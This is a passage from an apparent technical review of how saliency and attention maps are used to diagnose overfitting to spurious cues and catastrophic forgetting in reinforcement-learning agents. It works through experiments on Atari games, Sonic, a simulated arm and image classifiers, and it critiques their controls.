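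The final measurement should include both scores, not just the gap between them. Suppose an agent earns 5,000 on training levels and 1,000 on new ones, and retraining changes these scores to 3,000 and 1,000. The gap has halved from 4,000 to 2,000, but the agent is no better at new levels.

A linear example shows why training doesn't get rid of false cues. Suppose the correct output is $x$, the distance to the next obstacle, and a timer reading $z$ equals $x$ throughout training. An agent that outputs $ax + bz$ is always right in training as long as $a + b = 1$. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at $a = b = \tfrac{1}{2}$. On a new level where the timer is unrelated to the obstacle, it still has half the weight and makes the output wrong. With $n$ false cues, the real feature and each false cue get a weight of $1/(n+1)$. Song and colleagues prove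 a related result for a one-step linear control problem, in which gradient descent can't remove the part of the policy that depends on irrelevant observations. In their simulations of the full problem, the gap between training and test performance grew as they added more irrelevant numbers to the observation.

### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could expose a cue they had planted. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, with one position per action, and lit only the position for a strong expert agent's most probable action. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which these agents could do by reading the hint and ignoring the game. They trained control agents in the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so the control agents had to learn from the game itself.

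After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the agents with useful hints from the controls by watching them play. But in all three games, the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents with useful hints. Most students in a small survey could also spot this difference.

The control group makes this result convincing. Both groups had hint pixels in the same place, so a method that only traces edges would have highlighted them in both. The difference must come from what the networks had learned.

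But this was about as easy as such a test can be. The hints were always visible, were separate from the game objects, and showed the correct action. The researchers also knew where to look. Some maps highlighted the ball as well as the hints, so the agents may have used both. Showing the trained agents wrong hints and counting how often they followed them would have measured how much the agents relied on the hints.

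### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song and colleagues found a cue that nobody had planted in the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving forward, until the agents earned a reward of about 5,000. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as the agent advances. The timer counts up, and the background scrolls backwards.

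They then trained agents that could see only the scoreboard, and these also reached 5,000. These agents couldn't see the character or any obstacle, so they must have learned a routine tied to the numbers on the scoreboard. The scoreboard is enough for a high training score, but an agent that sees the whole picture may not use it the same way.

Finally, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 unseen levels. They did this for two network designs, NatureCNN and the larger IMPALA.

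| Network | Test reward with scoreboard | Test reward without scoreboard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 8.5% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 10.6% |

The standard deviation between training runs was 40. If each average covers five runs, the standard error of each difference is about 25, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A map had highlighted a feature, and training without that feature improved performance on new levels, which is much better evidence than the map alone.

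Still, the scoreboard explains only a small part of the overfitting. Even with the scoreboard removed, the test reward stayed far below 5,000, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the benchmark splits the test levels into several starting positions. The clouds and textures were still there, and in the linear example, removing one of three false cues only raises the weight of the real feature from a quarter to a third. Retraining with scrambled backgrounds would have shown how much of the remaining gap the clouds and textures caused. Covering a harmless part of the screen with a black rectangle would also have been a useful control.

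### Saliency per object in Breakout

The Sonic maps came from agents that had finished training. Beylier and colleagues, in their study of November 2025, which they have since revised, measured saliency throughout training. They used layer-wise relevance propagation and added up the results for each object. For an object $o$, the total is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

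where $X$ is their fixed set of inputs, $S$ is the set of most relevant units in the last hidden layer, $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $R_o^{(k)}$ is the part of that unit's own relevance that goes back to the object's pixels. Suppose one unit has a relevance of 0.6 and traces half of it to the bricks, while another has 0.4 and traces a quarter to them. The bricks then get 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. Comparing these values across objects gives each object's share of the saliency.

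They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN learn action values, but QR-DQN predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of an average. A2C and PPO train a policy and a value estimate together. In Breakout, agents from all four algorithms went through a similar early phase in which saliency moved from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before scores improved noticeably. Later, the saliency of DQN and QR-DQN agents moved back to the bricks.

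To test whether the difference affected behaviour, the researchers recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

A value of −1 means that the agent lost its entire score.

| Algorithm | Saliency on bricks | Final score | $\Delta r$ with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | About 60% | About 200 | Close to −1 |
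| QR-DQN | About 60% | About 400 | Close to −1 |
| A2C | About 20% | About 400 | About 0 |
| PPO | About 20% | About 400 | About 0 |

Recolouring the score display and a wall, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms. So the agents weren't failing just because something on the screen looked new. Lack of skill doesn't explain the collapse either, since QR-DQN played about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game.

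The link between brick saliency and fragility could be a coincidence, because it rests on only two groups of algorithms, which differ in many other ways. A further experiment makes that less likely, because saliency and fragility changed together within a single algorithm. DQN and QR-DQN keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this gives rare brick patterns too much influence, so they trained agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and a million steps. With the larger buffers, the bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25% to about 60%. Among DQN agents that played about equally well, those with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three agents per setting.

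It was sensible for the agents to use the bricks, but they mistakenly depended on the bricks' colour, which never varied in training. An agent that recognised bricks in any colour might have had the same 60% saliency share, so the share doesn't show whether an agent depends on colour.

The profiles of the four algorithms also differed in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Separation between the algorithms scored between 0.80 and 0.93 in the four games, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The p-value was 0.01 in each game, the lowest possible with 99 random reshuffles. This shows that each algorithm, with its particular settings, leaves a recognisable pattern of saliency, but not that any of the patterns is a sign of overfitting.

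Other saliency methods reproduced the main Breakout result. But SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also gave the bricks more saliency in the A2C and PPO agents that didn't depend on the bricks' colour. Beylier and colleagues suspect that noisy saliency from the ball or the score display spilled over into the bricks. A high share of saliency on the bricks is therefore a reason to run the recolouring test but can't replace it.

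Another weakness is that the profile covers only the objects someone has listed. When the researchers included the background in a two-ball version of Pong, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring all put more than 60% of the saliency there, which a profile without the background would leave out. In Sonic, the profile would have missed the clouds unless someone had thought to list them. The researchers acknowledge that distances and speeds are also hard to assign to pixels.

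### A second ball in Pong

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, built the two-ball game to see whether saliency follows what the agent gets rewarded for. The later study used the same three versions:

| Version | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing | None |
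| Distractor | Same | Bounces like the first but brings no reward |
| Dual | Same | +1 for each return, −1 for each miss |

The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on each version. The first ball had higher saliency in the distractor version, and the second had higher saliency in the dual version. But the useless second ball still had noticeable saliency in the distractor agents. To test whether it affected their play, the researchers sent both balls towards the agent to arrive at the same moment, farther apart than the paddle's length, so the agent could hit only one. Over 100 such trials, agents mostly hit the ball with higher saliency, but distractor agents hit the second ball some of the time.

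The agreement between saliency and choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward differs between the versions and could have shaped saliency and choice independently. The evidence would be more convincing if, among agents trained on the same version, those with more saliency on the second ball also hit it more often.

Beylier and colleagues interpret the distractor agents' interest in the second ball as an unintended strategy that came from the reward. A simpler explanation may be that the agents sometimes mistook one ball for the other. The game's preprocessing converts every frame to greyscale. The first ball has the colour (236, 236, 236), and the second is yellow (255, 255, 0), which has a brightness of about 226 under the usual conversion formula, so the two would look almost identical to the agents. This also weakens a control in which the researchers swapped the balls'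 colours and found the same preferences, because the swap would hardly have changed what the agents saw. Repeating the experiment with a bright ball and a dark one would show whether the agents were confusing the two. Removing the second ball during play would also show whether it lowered the distractor agents' scores.

### Moving buttons

In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A display shows a colour, and the arm has to press the button of that colour within four seconds. The agent receives a camera image and proprioception, which is the arm's signals about its joints and muscles. Agents trained with the buttons in fixed positions had more saliency on proprioception than on vision. The researchers suspected a kind of muscle memory, in which the agent uses vision to read the display but not to find the button.

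To test this, they trained new agents with the buttons' positions shifted randomly by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, saliency on the buttons was higher in the ten new agents than in ten agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009). The researchers call this a paired test, but the p-value and the effect size of 1.31 fit an unpaired one. With gradient maps, the average difference was in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive.

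However, moving the buttons also makes the task much harder. The agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average, while those with moving buttons scored −4.5, so they had barely learned the task. The same study shows that saliency changes a great deal during training. The moving-button agents' saliency may therefore differ because they were at an earlier stage of learning, whether or not the fixed-button agents had overfitted.

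More tests in the custom Pong game show how hard this problem is to avoid. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, it had more saliency even in untrained networks. The agents also learned faster, in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. When the researchers made the ball faster without changing its size, training took about 4 million steps, and the agent's own paddle ended up with more saliency than the opponent's. A change in the environment can affect the saliency method, the difficulty of the task and the agent's strategy all at once. Subtracting the untrained network's profile would help with the effect on the saliency method, but not with the other two.

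For the arm, a direct test would be to move the buttons while agents trained with fixed buttons play. If an agent presses the empty spot where the button used to be, it was relying on muscle memory. Another option is to make the fixed-button task harder in some other way, such as by requiring more force, and check that saliency on the buttons doesn't rise. But relying on muscle memory is overfitting only if the buttons will move in the agent's intended use.

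### Simplified Atari games

Blüml and colleagues make games easier so that added difficulty can't explain a drop in an agent's performance. An agent that does worse in a harder game may just lack the skill. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of them simplifications, made by overwriting values in the game's memory while it runs. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the cars stand still. Others remove the deadly monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo and keep the floating blocks of ice in Frostbite in place.

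To check that the variations are easier, they recruited about 130 people through an online platform. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars but also pays more for each robbery, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze has a different layout.

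The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games. Agents trained with the IMPALA algorithm, which used a larger network, lost more than half of their performance in 10 of the 15 games, after correcting for the score of random play. Agents trained with the other algorithms that learn from pixels, including DQN and PPO, lost even more.

Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations from ones in which most agents did worse and which they expected people to handle, so the failure rate of two in three can't be generalized to all simplified games. A broader set of about 30 variations in 17 games is a better guide. Every type of agent did significantly worse in those too, but IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players.

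A drop in an easier game shows that the agent's skill depended on something in the original game, but doesn't identify what. Stopping the cars, for example, removes a danger but also produces frames that the agent has never seen. Results from agents that work from a list of objects narrow down the cause a little. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, so the pixel agents' trouble with new colours must come from how they process the image. But most gameplay changes still lowered the performance of the object-based agents, and better vision wouldn't fix that. The most robust of them, which choose their moves with decision trees, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

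Small changes to a game identify the cause of a failure more precisely. One variation of Space Invaders moves the shields to the right by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice. An agent that fails in this variation must depend on the exact position of the shields, or on something tied to it. Saliency maps could help researchers choose such changes. If the shields are bright on the map, researchers could try moving them first.

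### Cues that nobody suspects

Researchers had chosen to look at the hint pixels, the Breakout bricks and the Pong balls. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the harder case in which the person reading the map doesn't know what the cue is. It covers image classifiers, not agents. In one task, a network estimates a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty, which taught the network to use the tag. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other images changed its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if no planted cue changed its answers more than 10% of the time.

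The saliency maps were compared on a visual similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal networks on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |

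The top row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the faulty network's input image contains it. The bottom row is more worrying, because the maps also highlight the tag for a network that doesn't use it. Guided backpropagation does best in the top row but also gives the most false alarms. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods detected it reliably.

The middle row simulates a person who has only ordinary images and doesn't know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this person. That seems right for guided backpropagation, since the two networks' maps are very similar. The gradient maps do differ, with a similarity of 0.37, but maps from two normal networks might differ just as much, and a person with only one network has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, in contrast,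 that some kinds of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well they do it.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, supports the pessimistic view. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a network, from 1 to 5. For faulty networks, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible false cues. Only people given both a warning and a method that tests for named concepts clearly rejected the faulty networks, with a median rating of 2.

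Agents are easier to check than these classifiers in one respect, because a game's timer or score display is in every frame and the researcher doesn't need to find images that contain it. But false alarms are just as much of a problem, and some cues never appear on the screen.

Greydanus and colleagues' 2017 conclusion that the Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent concerned a cue of this kind. They based it on the map alone, without a control group like the one they used for the hint pixels. A map can't highlight a memorised series of actions because no pixels correspond to it, so the areas left dark could at most suggest memorisation.

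Rosynski and colleagues made a similar prediction about agents in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. Their agents scored well by staying at one depth and shooting at whatever appeared to the left or right. The gradients on the fish varied in strength with depth, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents had learned to avoid parts of the sea. They expected such agents to cope badly if the game changed, but they didn't test this, for example by making the fish appear at other depths.

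A simple test for overfitting in the Pong agent needs no saliency map. Many Atari experiments now make the game repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 25%, whatever the agent chooses, and Blüml and colleagues trained their agents this way. An agent that reacts to the ball can correct for the occasional repeated move, but one that plays back a fixed series of actions would soon be out of step with the game.

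## Diagnosing catastrophic forgetting

Unlike overfitting, which shows when an agent meets something new, forgetting shows when it returns to something it learned earlier. Researchers can establish forgetting without saliency maps, and it makes sense to do so before drawing any, because a map can change between checkpoints even when the agent has lost no ability.

### Retesting old checkpoints

To test for forgetting, a researcher switches learning off, puts each checkpoint back in the old task and records its average score over many episodes. The starting states and the amount of random exploration have to be the same for every checkpoint. If $A_{i,j}$ is the score on task $i$ after training on task $j$, and $T$ is the last task, the amount forgotten is

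$$F_i = \max_j A_{i,j} - A_{i,T}$$

Taking the maximum score across checkpoints exaggerates forgetting when scores are noisy. Suppose 20 checkpoints play equally well and each one's average score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 20 averages will be about 19 points too high by luck. Testing that checkpoint again on new episodes removes this bias.

An agent can forget even if its task never changes. In a 2017 experiment with Pong, researchers counted it as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the normal game. A person blocked moves that would take the paddle there until a network trained on the person's decisions took over. The agent mastered Pong, but it never completely stopped trying the blocked moves, even though it received a large penalty for each attempt.

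One possible reason was that the agent picks its moves at random according to its probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. Another was that later training kept undoing the lesson. The researchers varied both and counted attempted catastrophes per episode (standard errors in brackets):

| How the agent chose its moves | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
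| Always the likeliest move | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness didn't lower the rate while learning continued, but switching learning off lowered it in both rows. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move also kept varying between about 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. Differences between frames can cause part of this variation, but frames also varied with learning off, when the agent that always took the most likely move made no attempts.

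The agent probably forgot because it had become so good at avoiding the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames, it attempted a catastrophe in only about one frame in 100,000, so it was rarely penalized during training. Updates from other situations could then raise the probability of the catastrophic move until the agent tried it and was penalized again. The results with learning off also depend on when the researchers stopped training, since a checkpoint saved while that probability was 0.3 would have done badly. Testing several frozen checkpoints would show how much the stopping point matters.

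### Interference within a single game

In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) argue that learning one part of a game often damages what the network has learned about another. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent quickly reached 6,600 points and then stopped improving. They copied its network and had the copy start every episode where the original had got stuck. What the copy learned there could not harm the original's play in the earlier rooms, and the copy reached scores of up to 14,500.

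The same procedure raised the scores of Rainbow, a successor to the deep Q-network, by a median of 25.0% across the Atari games. Training the original agent for twice as long raised scores by only 3.3%, or by 7.4% when its network was also doubled in size.

The 25% doesn't measure interference alone, because the copy spent all its time in the difficult part of the game, while the original had to replay the beginning in every episode. Fedus and colleagues point out that the original's stored experience did include states beyond the plateau, but the copy saw far more of them. A direct test for forgetting would be to put the copy back at the start of the game and see whether it can still get through the early rooms.

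Another of their experiments comes closer to that test. They divided games into segments by score, trained the network on one segment and measured how its prediction errors changed in the others. They held the training targets fixed, so errors could change only if the network's predictions changed. In Pong, training on one segment mostly reduced errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased errors in all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments did more damage to earlier ones than the reverse.

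They plotted these results as a grid, with a row for each segment trained on, a column for each segment tested, and red wherever the errors rose. The grid needs much less interpretation than a saliency map because its colours represent a measured effect of training. But a larger prediction error doesn't necessarily change the agent's move, so the grid can't replace retesting the agent's score.

### Other reasons for a change in play

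A later checkpoint can score worse because it reaches different states. Suppose the old checkpoint left the first room by the left door and the new one leaves by the right door, which leads to harder rooms. The new checkpoint may still play well in the rooms behind the left door. The researcher can test this by starting both checkpoints from the same saved states, including some from the middle of the game. If the new checkpoint does as well as the old one from the rooms behind the left door, it can still play them but no longer reaches them.

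Another possibility is that the network has become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This is separate from forgetting, and researchers can test for it by retraining the later checkpoint on the old task and comparing it with a fresh network. If the fresh network needs 10 million frames to reach the old score and the checkpoint needs only 1 million, the checkpoint had forgotten the task but could still learn. If the checkpoint needs 30 million, it has probably lost plasticity too. In Montezuma's Revenge, copies that started with the stuck agent's weights still made progress, so lost plasticity doesn't explain why that agent was stuck.

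Policy churn is rapid switching of the preferred action in many states after only a few updates. Agents that take the action with the highest value are prone to it, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two close values. If left has a value of 2.00 and right 1.99, lowering the first and raising the second by 0.01 makes the agent go right. A map of preferred actions would show a complete reversal, although the switch barely reduces the expected return if the values are accurate. Comparing checkpoints that are only a few updates apart shows how much churn occurs in ordinary training. Churn tends to go back and forth, whereas a forgotten skill usually stays lost until the agent practises it again. The Pong agent falls somewhere in between, since its caution kept coming back but each lapse badly hurt its performance.

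### Drawing the same states at every checkpoint

Once a retest shows that performance on the old task has dropped, maps can help locate the loss. The researcher saves a set of old-task states before the new training begins, then draws saliency, attention and policy maps of those same states at every checkpoint, so that only the network differs. For an agent with memory, the researcher must also save the preceding frames and run them through each checkpoint. Copying the old memory vector isn't enough, because a later network may use the same numbers differently.

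Saliency maps from different checkpoints have to be computed for the same output. If the old checkpoint moves up and the new one moves down, maps of "the chosen action" are for two different actions. It is better to compute both maps for the action that the old checkpoint chose.

A simple measure of change is the one that Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use in *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers*. They call it attention drift:

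$$D_t = \frac{\lVert A_t - A_1 \rVert}{\lVert A_1 \rVert}$$

Here $A_1$ is the attention map of an old-task image just after training on that task, $A_t$ is the map of the same image after task $t$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a Pong agent's attention weights on the ball, its own paddle, the opponent's paddle and the score display change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3). The difference, (−0.3, 0, 0, 0.3), has length √0.18, or 0.424. The original map has length √0.54, or 0.735, so the drift is 0.424/0.735, or 58%.

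This figure differs from the share of attention that moved, which is 30%. If all the weight moves from one position to another, the drift is 141%. Drift also depends on how concentrated the original map was. In the example, moving a weight of 0.2 from the ball to the score display gives a drift of 38%, but moving 0.2 between two positions of a uniform map with four entries gives 57%. The formula also ignores distance, so attention that lags one cell behind the ball can count as much as attention that jumps to the other side of the screen.

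The same formula works for saliency maps if the researcher first scales each map so that its entries add up to 1. Otherwise, doubling every saliency score would count as a drift of 100%, even though the picture would look the same. For a policy map, the researcher can use half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If the probabilities change from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the drift is 0.3. Besides the average, it helps to list the largest changes in states the old agent often visited.

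These figures need a baseline, because maps also change when an agent keeps training on the old task. The researcher can train one copy of the old checkpoint on the new task and a second copy on the old task for the same number of updates. Only drift in the first copy's maps beyond the drift in the second's is likely to have come from the new task.

### When the score and the map disagree

| Old-task score | Map | Possible cause in Pong | Test |
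|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | New training left the relevant parts of the network alone | Hide the highlighted objects at both checkpoints and compare the scores |
| Held | Moved | The agent now uses the opponent's paddle instead of the ball | Make the paddle and the ball move independently |
| Lost | Held | The network still detects the ball but turns its position into the wrong move | Put the old output layer back and retest |
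| Lost | Moved | The network no longer detects the ball | Copy in the early layers' activity from the old checkpoint |

If an agent's score holds steady while its map changes, the change may be harmless, for example if the new cue is as dependable as the old one. But it can also mean that the agent has become more fragile in a way its score doesn't show. The Breakout agents that failed when the bricks were recoloured are a partial example, since their saliency had moved back to the bricks late in training.

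An agent's game score can collapse while its saliency map stays the same. Suppose a Pong agent has two actions, and its logits for up and down are $x$ and $−x$, where $x$ is the height of the ball above the paddle. Later training reverses the two signs, so the agent always moves away from the ball. If blurring the ball changes $x$ by 2, each logit rises or falls by 2 both before and after the reversal, so the blur score is ½(4 + 4) = 4 both times. The rest of the map is also identical, as are a gradient map plotted without signs and any attention map from earlier in the network.

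Even SARFA gives the same result for the chosen action, because the agent is now exactly as confident in the wrong move as it was in the right one. Explaining the old action at both checkpoints would reveal the change, as would a policy heatmap. An unchanged saliency map therefore doesn't prove that the agent has kept its ability. It can show that the output still depends on the ball, but not whether the agent moves towards it.

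When both score and map change, the agent may be failing because it looks in the wrong place, but the two changes may also have a common cause, such as damage to an early layer, or be unrelated. Restoring parts of the old network one at a time, as in the last column of the table, is a better way to find the cause than comparing maps. If restoring a part doesn't help, that is only weak evidence that the part wasn't the cause, since it may no longer fit the layers around it.

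### Familiar maps in a network that has forgotten

Most work comparing maps before and after forgetting is on networks that process photographs. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning by Deep Visualization*, studied a network that writes captions for photographs. They trained it on 19 object classes and then added five more, one at a time. Its score on the old classes, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 77.8 to 11.3.

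They then looked for changes in the five blocks of layers that process the image, using one photograph from each of 12 old classes. For each block, they chose the internal map that best overlapped a human-drawn outline of the object. The overlap was about the same before and after the new training, although the captions had become nearly useless.

The network's score fell while its maps still matched the objects, but the way the maps were chosen made that match likely. A block contains hundreds of maps or more, and the best of so many will probably fit the outline of a large object regardless of what the network has forgotten. However, the overlap between the network's new maps and its own old ones did fall, most sharply at the third block.

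Nguyen and colleagues inferred that the most severe forgetting happened in the third and fourth blocks, and they retrained the network with the most changeable blocks frozen. The old-class score was 33.0 instead of 11.3. Freezing the whole part of the network that writes the sentences, which requires no map, gave a higher old-class score of 35.3, but the map-based choice did better on the new classes, with 45.6 against 36.5.

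In a later version of the work, *Explaining How Deep Neural Networks Forget by Deep Visualization* (2020), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues froze the blocks before the one with the sharpest drop, reasoning that errors in early blocks carry over into later ones. The old-class score was 9.5, compared with 4.9 for ordinary retraining and 9.7 for an established method that uses no maps. These experiments suggest that the maps are moderately useful for deciding what to freeze. One could test where the network lost its ability by putting the old third block back into the retrained network and measuring how much of the score returned.

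### Training a network to keep its maps

If a changed map sometimes accompanies forgetting, keeping the map the same might prevent it. Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*. Many methods reduce forgetting by storing some old images and mixing them into later training, which is known as replay. They also stored a saliency map for each image and added a penalty for changing it:

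$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x} \lVert S_t(x) - S_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the usual training loss, the sum runs over the $m$ stored images, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between the current map and the stored one. The experiments mostly used Grad-CAM, whose maps took up very little space because they had only 7 by 7 cells.

The penalty improved accuracy by 2–4% on one set of photographs and 3–6% on another, across several methods. This is decent evidence that keeping old maps helps a classifier. It doesn't show that the network forgets because its maps change, since a penalty that keeps the network close to its earlier state in some other way might work as well. A good comparison would preserve an equally large set of internal values that don't form a saliency map.

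Another test, on photographs of birds, measured how often the brightest point of the map fell on the bird. After the last task, it did so in 54.0% of cases with plain replay and 58.5% with the map penalty. For a method called TOPIC, adding the penalty raised the figure from 72.7% to 74.2%. But the drop caused by learning later tasks also grew, from 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points, so the penalty didn't make TOPIC's maps more stable by this measure.

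When the map's brightest point was on the bird, the network trained with replay and the map penalty named the species correctly only 66.8% of the time at the end of training, compared with 65.1% without the penalty. Finding a bird is much easier than identifying its species, so a coarse map can locate the bird correctly even when the network gets the species wrong.

Lu and colleagues regard attention drift as a primary source of forgetting. Their method preserves attention in a transformer that classifies images. After each task, it records which positions received the most attention, and during the next task it blocks the part of the gradient that passes through those positions. After ten tasks, attention on images from the first task had drifted by 6.0%, compared with 25.9% after ordinary retraining.

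Their own controls make that doubtful:

| Positions blocked | Forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.31 | 49.43% |
| Those with low attention | 7.56 | 69.55% |
| Random, same number as those with high attention | 4.22 | 73.27% |
| Those with high attention | 4.84 | 81.17% |

Blocking random positions prevented forgetting as well as blocking the positions that had received attention, on both datasets. The attention-based choice gave higher final accuracy. Since random blocking led to no more forgetting, its lower accuracy must mean that the network learned the new tasks less well. It would be useful to measure attention drift under random blocking, because if drift were high while forgetting stayed low, it could hardly be the main cause of forgetting.

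The experiment also froze most of the network and trained only the classifier and the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, so nearly any damage had to come through the attention layers. When all layers are trained, forgetting could occur elsewhere while the attention weights stay the same.

### Preserving a mistake

*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, October 2026) claims that a classifier can keep its accuracy while its saliency moves from useful features to misleading ones, such as the leaves behind a bird. It also claims that training a network to match its own old saliency maps can reinforce such an error.

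They credit the first claim to Ebrahimi and colleagues, but in that paper's example of a drifting map, the prediction also becomes wrong. The claim is plausible because a model can reach the same accuracy using either of two cues that always occur together. Demonstrating it would require checkpoints with equal accuracy on ordinary old-task images, and a test in which the later checkpoint fails when the background changes.

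To see why the second claim holds, suppose that when the network stores a map, 60% of the saliency is on the leaves and 40% on the bird. If later training improves this to 20% and 80%, the penalty is |0.2 − 0.6| + |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.8, and training pushes the network back towards its earlier mistake of focusing on the leaves.

This shows how the method preserves an error, but not how it makes the error grow. The stored map doesn't change, so the target for saliency on the leaves can't rise. The error could still spread if the same saliency pattern carries over to later tasks and is stored in new maps.

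Elisha and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the targets from outside the network. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a segmentation model finds them in the stored images. Training then rewards relevance in those regions. On a set of skin photographs used to test reliance on skin tone, their method was 60.47% accurate, compared with 38.69% for Ebrahimi and colleagues' method and 58.13% for one designed to remove such biases. Their method's maps also overlapped better with the outlines of birds, but the training had rewarded something close to this.

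These comparisons show that outside targets work better, but they don't test the loop itself. In the same paper, matching old maps still did better than plain replay. On the bird photographs, it reduced forgetting from 14.25 to 9.10 points and raised accuracy from 64.34% to 72.21%. A direct test would start with two copies of a network that has learned a planted false cue. Both would train on images without the cue, but only one would match its old maps. If that copy depended on the cue for longer, matching the old maps would be the cause.

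Training a network to reproduce its old maps also weakens the maps as evidence. If they then stay stable, that shows the training worked, but it is no longer an independent check on what the network uses.

### What has been shown for agents

The results on preserving maps may not apply to agents, because an agent that makes one different move may never return to the states on which its maps look right. The Pong and Atari experiments show forgetting in attempted moves, scores and prediction errors, but they don't show whether a saliency or attention map would have revealed it.

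*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023), a master's thesis put online in August 2026, studied agents that navigate a graph of junctions. The agents trained for 2,500 episodes on one graph and 2,500 on an altered version, then returned to the first graph and walked from its western edge to its eastern edge. Graham drew these walks on the graph. Some agents circled around the entrance to a shortcut through the centre, while others found the entrance but got lost inside. These two kinds of failure would look the same in a count of steps, but the drawings distinguish them, although each drawing shows only one walk.

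In 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, Graham found no significant effect of the similarity between the two graphs on forgetting. However, the measure of forgetting was rough, because it was the absolute difference between the number of steps the agent took before and after the second round of training. An agent that got faster therefore also counted as having forgotten.

The agent also chose its moves with considerable randomness during the test. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, an agent 20 steps away should value a step towards the goal at 0.9¹⁹, or 0.135, and a step away from it at 0.9²¹, or 0.109. With Graham's softmax setting, an agent choosing between these two would move towards the goal only 56% of the time. Long detours could therefore occur without any forgetting, and repeating the walk many times with the same stored values would show how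 often they do.

This agent has no neural network to draw a saliency or attention map from, because it stores a separate value for each action at each junction. It forgets when training on the second graph overwrites a value that the first graph also uses. In a neural network, training on one state can change the agent's behaviour in states it hasn't visited for a long time, so the retest has to include old states that no longer come up in play.

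## How researchers and lay viewers read the pictures

Most people see saliency maps in papers or videos and can't run the agent themselves, so they have to rely on the picture and the conclusion its makers drew from it. Atrey and colleagues surveyed such conclusions in 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency or attention map. They found 46 claims, spread across 11 of these papers, that used a map as evidence about an agent.

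### Forty-six claims

All 46 claims equated the salient area with what the agent was focusing on. Forty (87%) also included an inference about what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence, and none of those three was based on gradient or attention maps.

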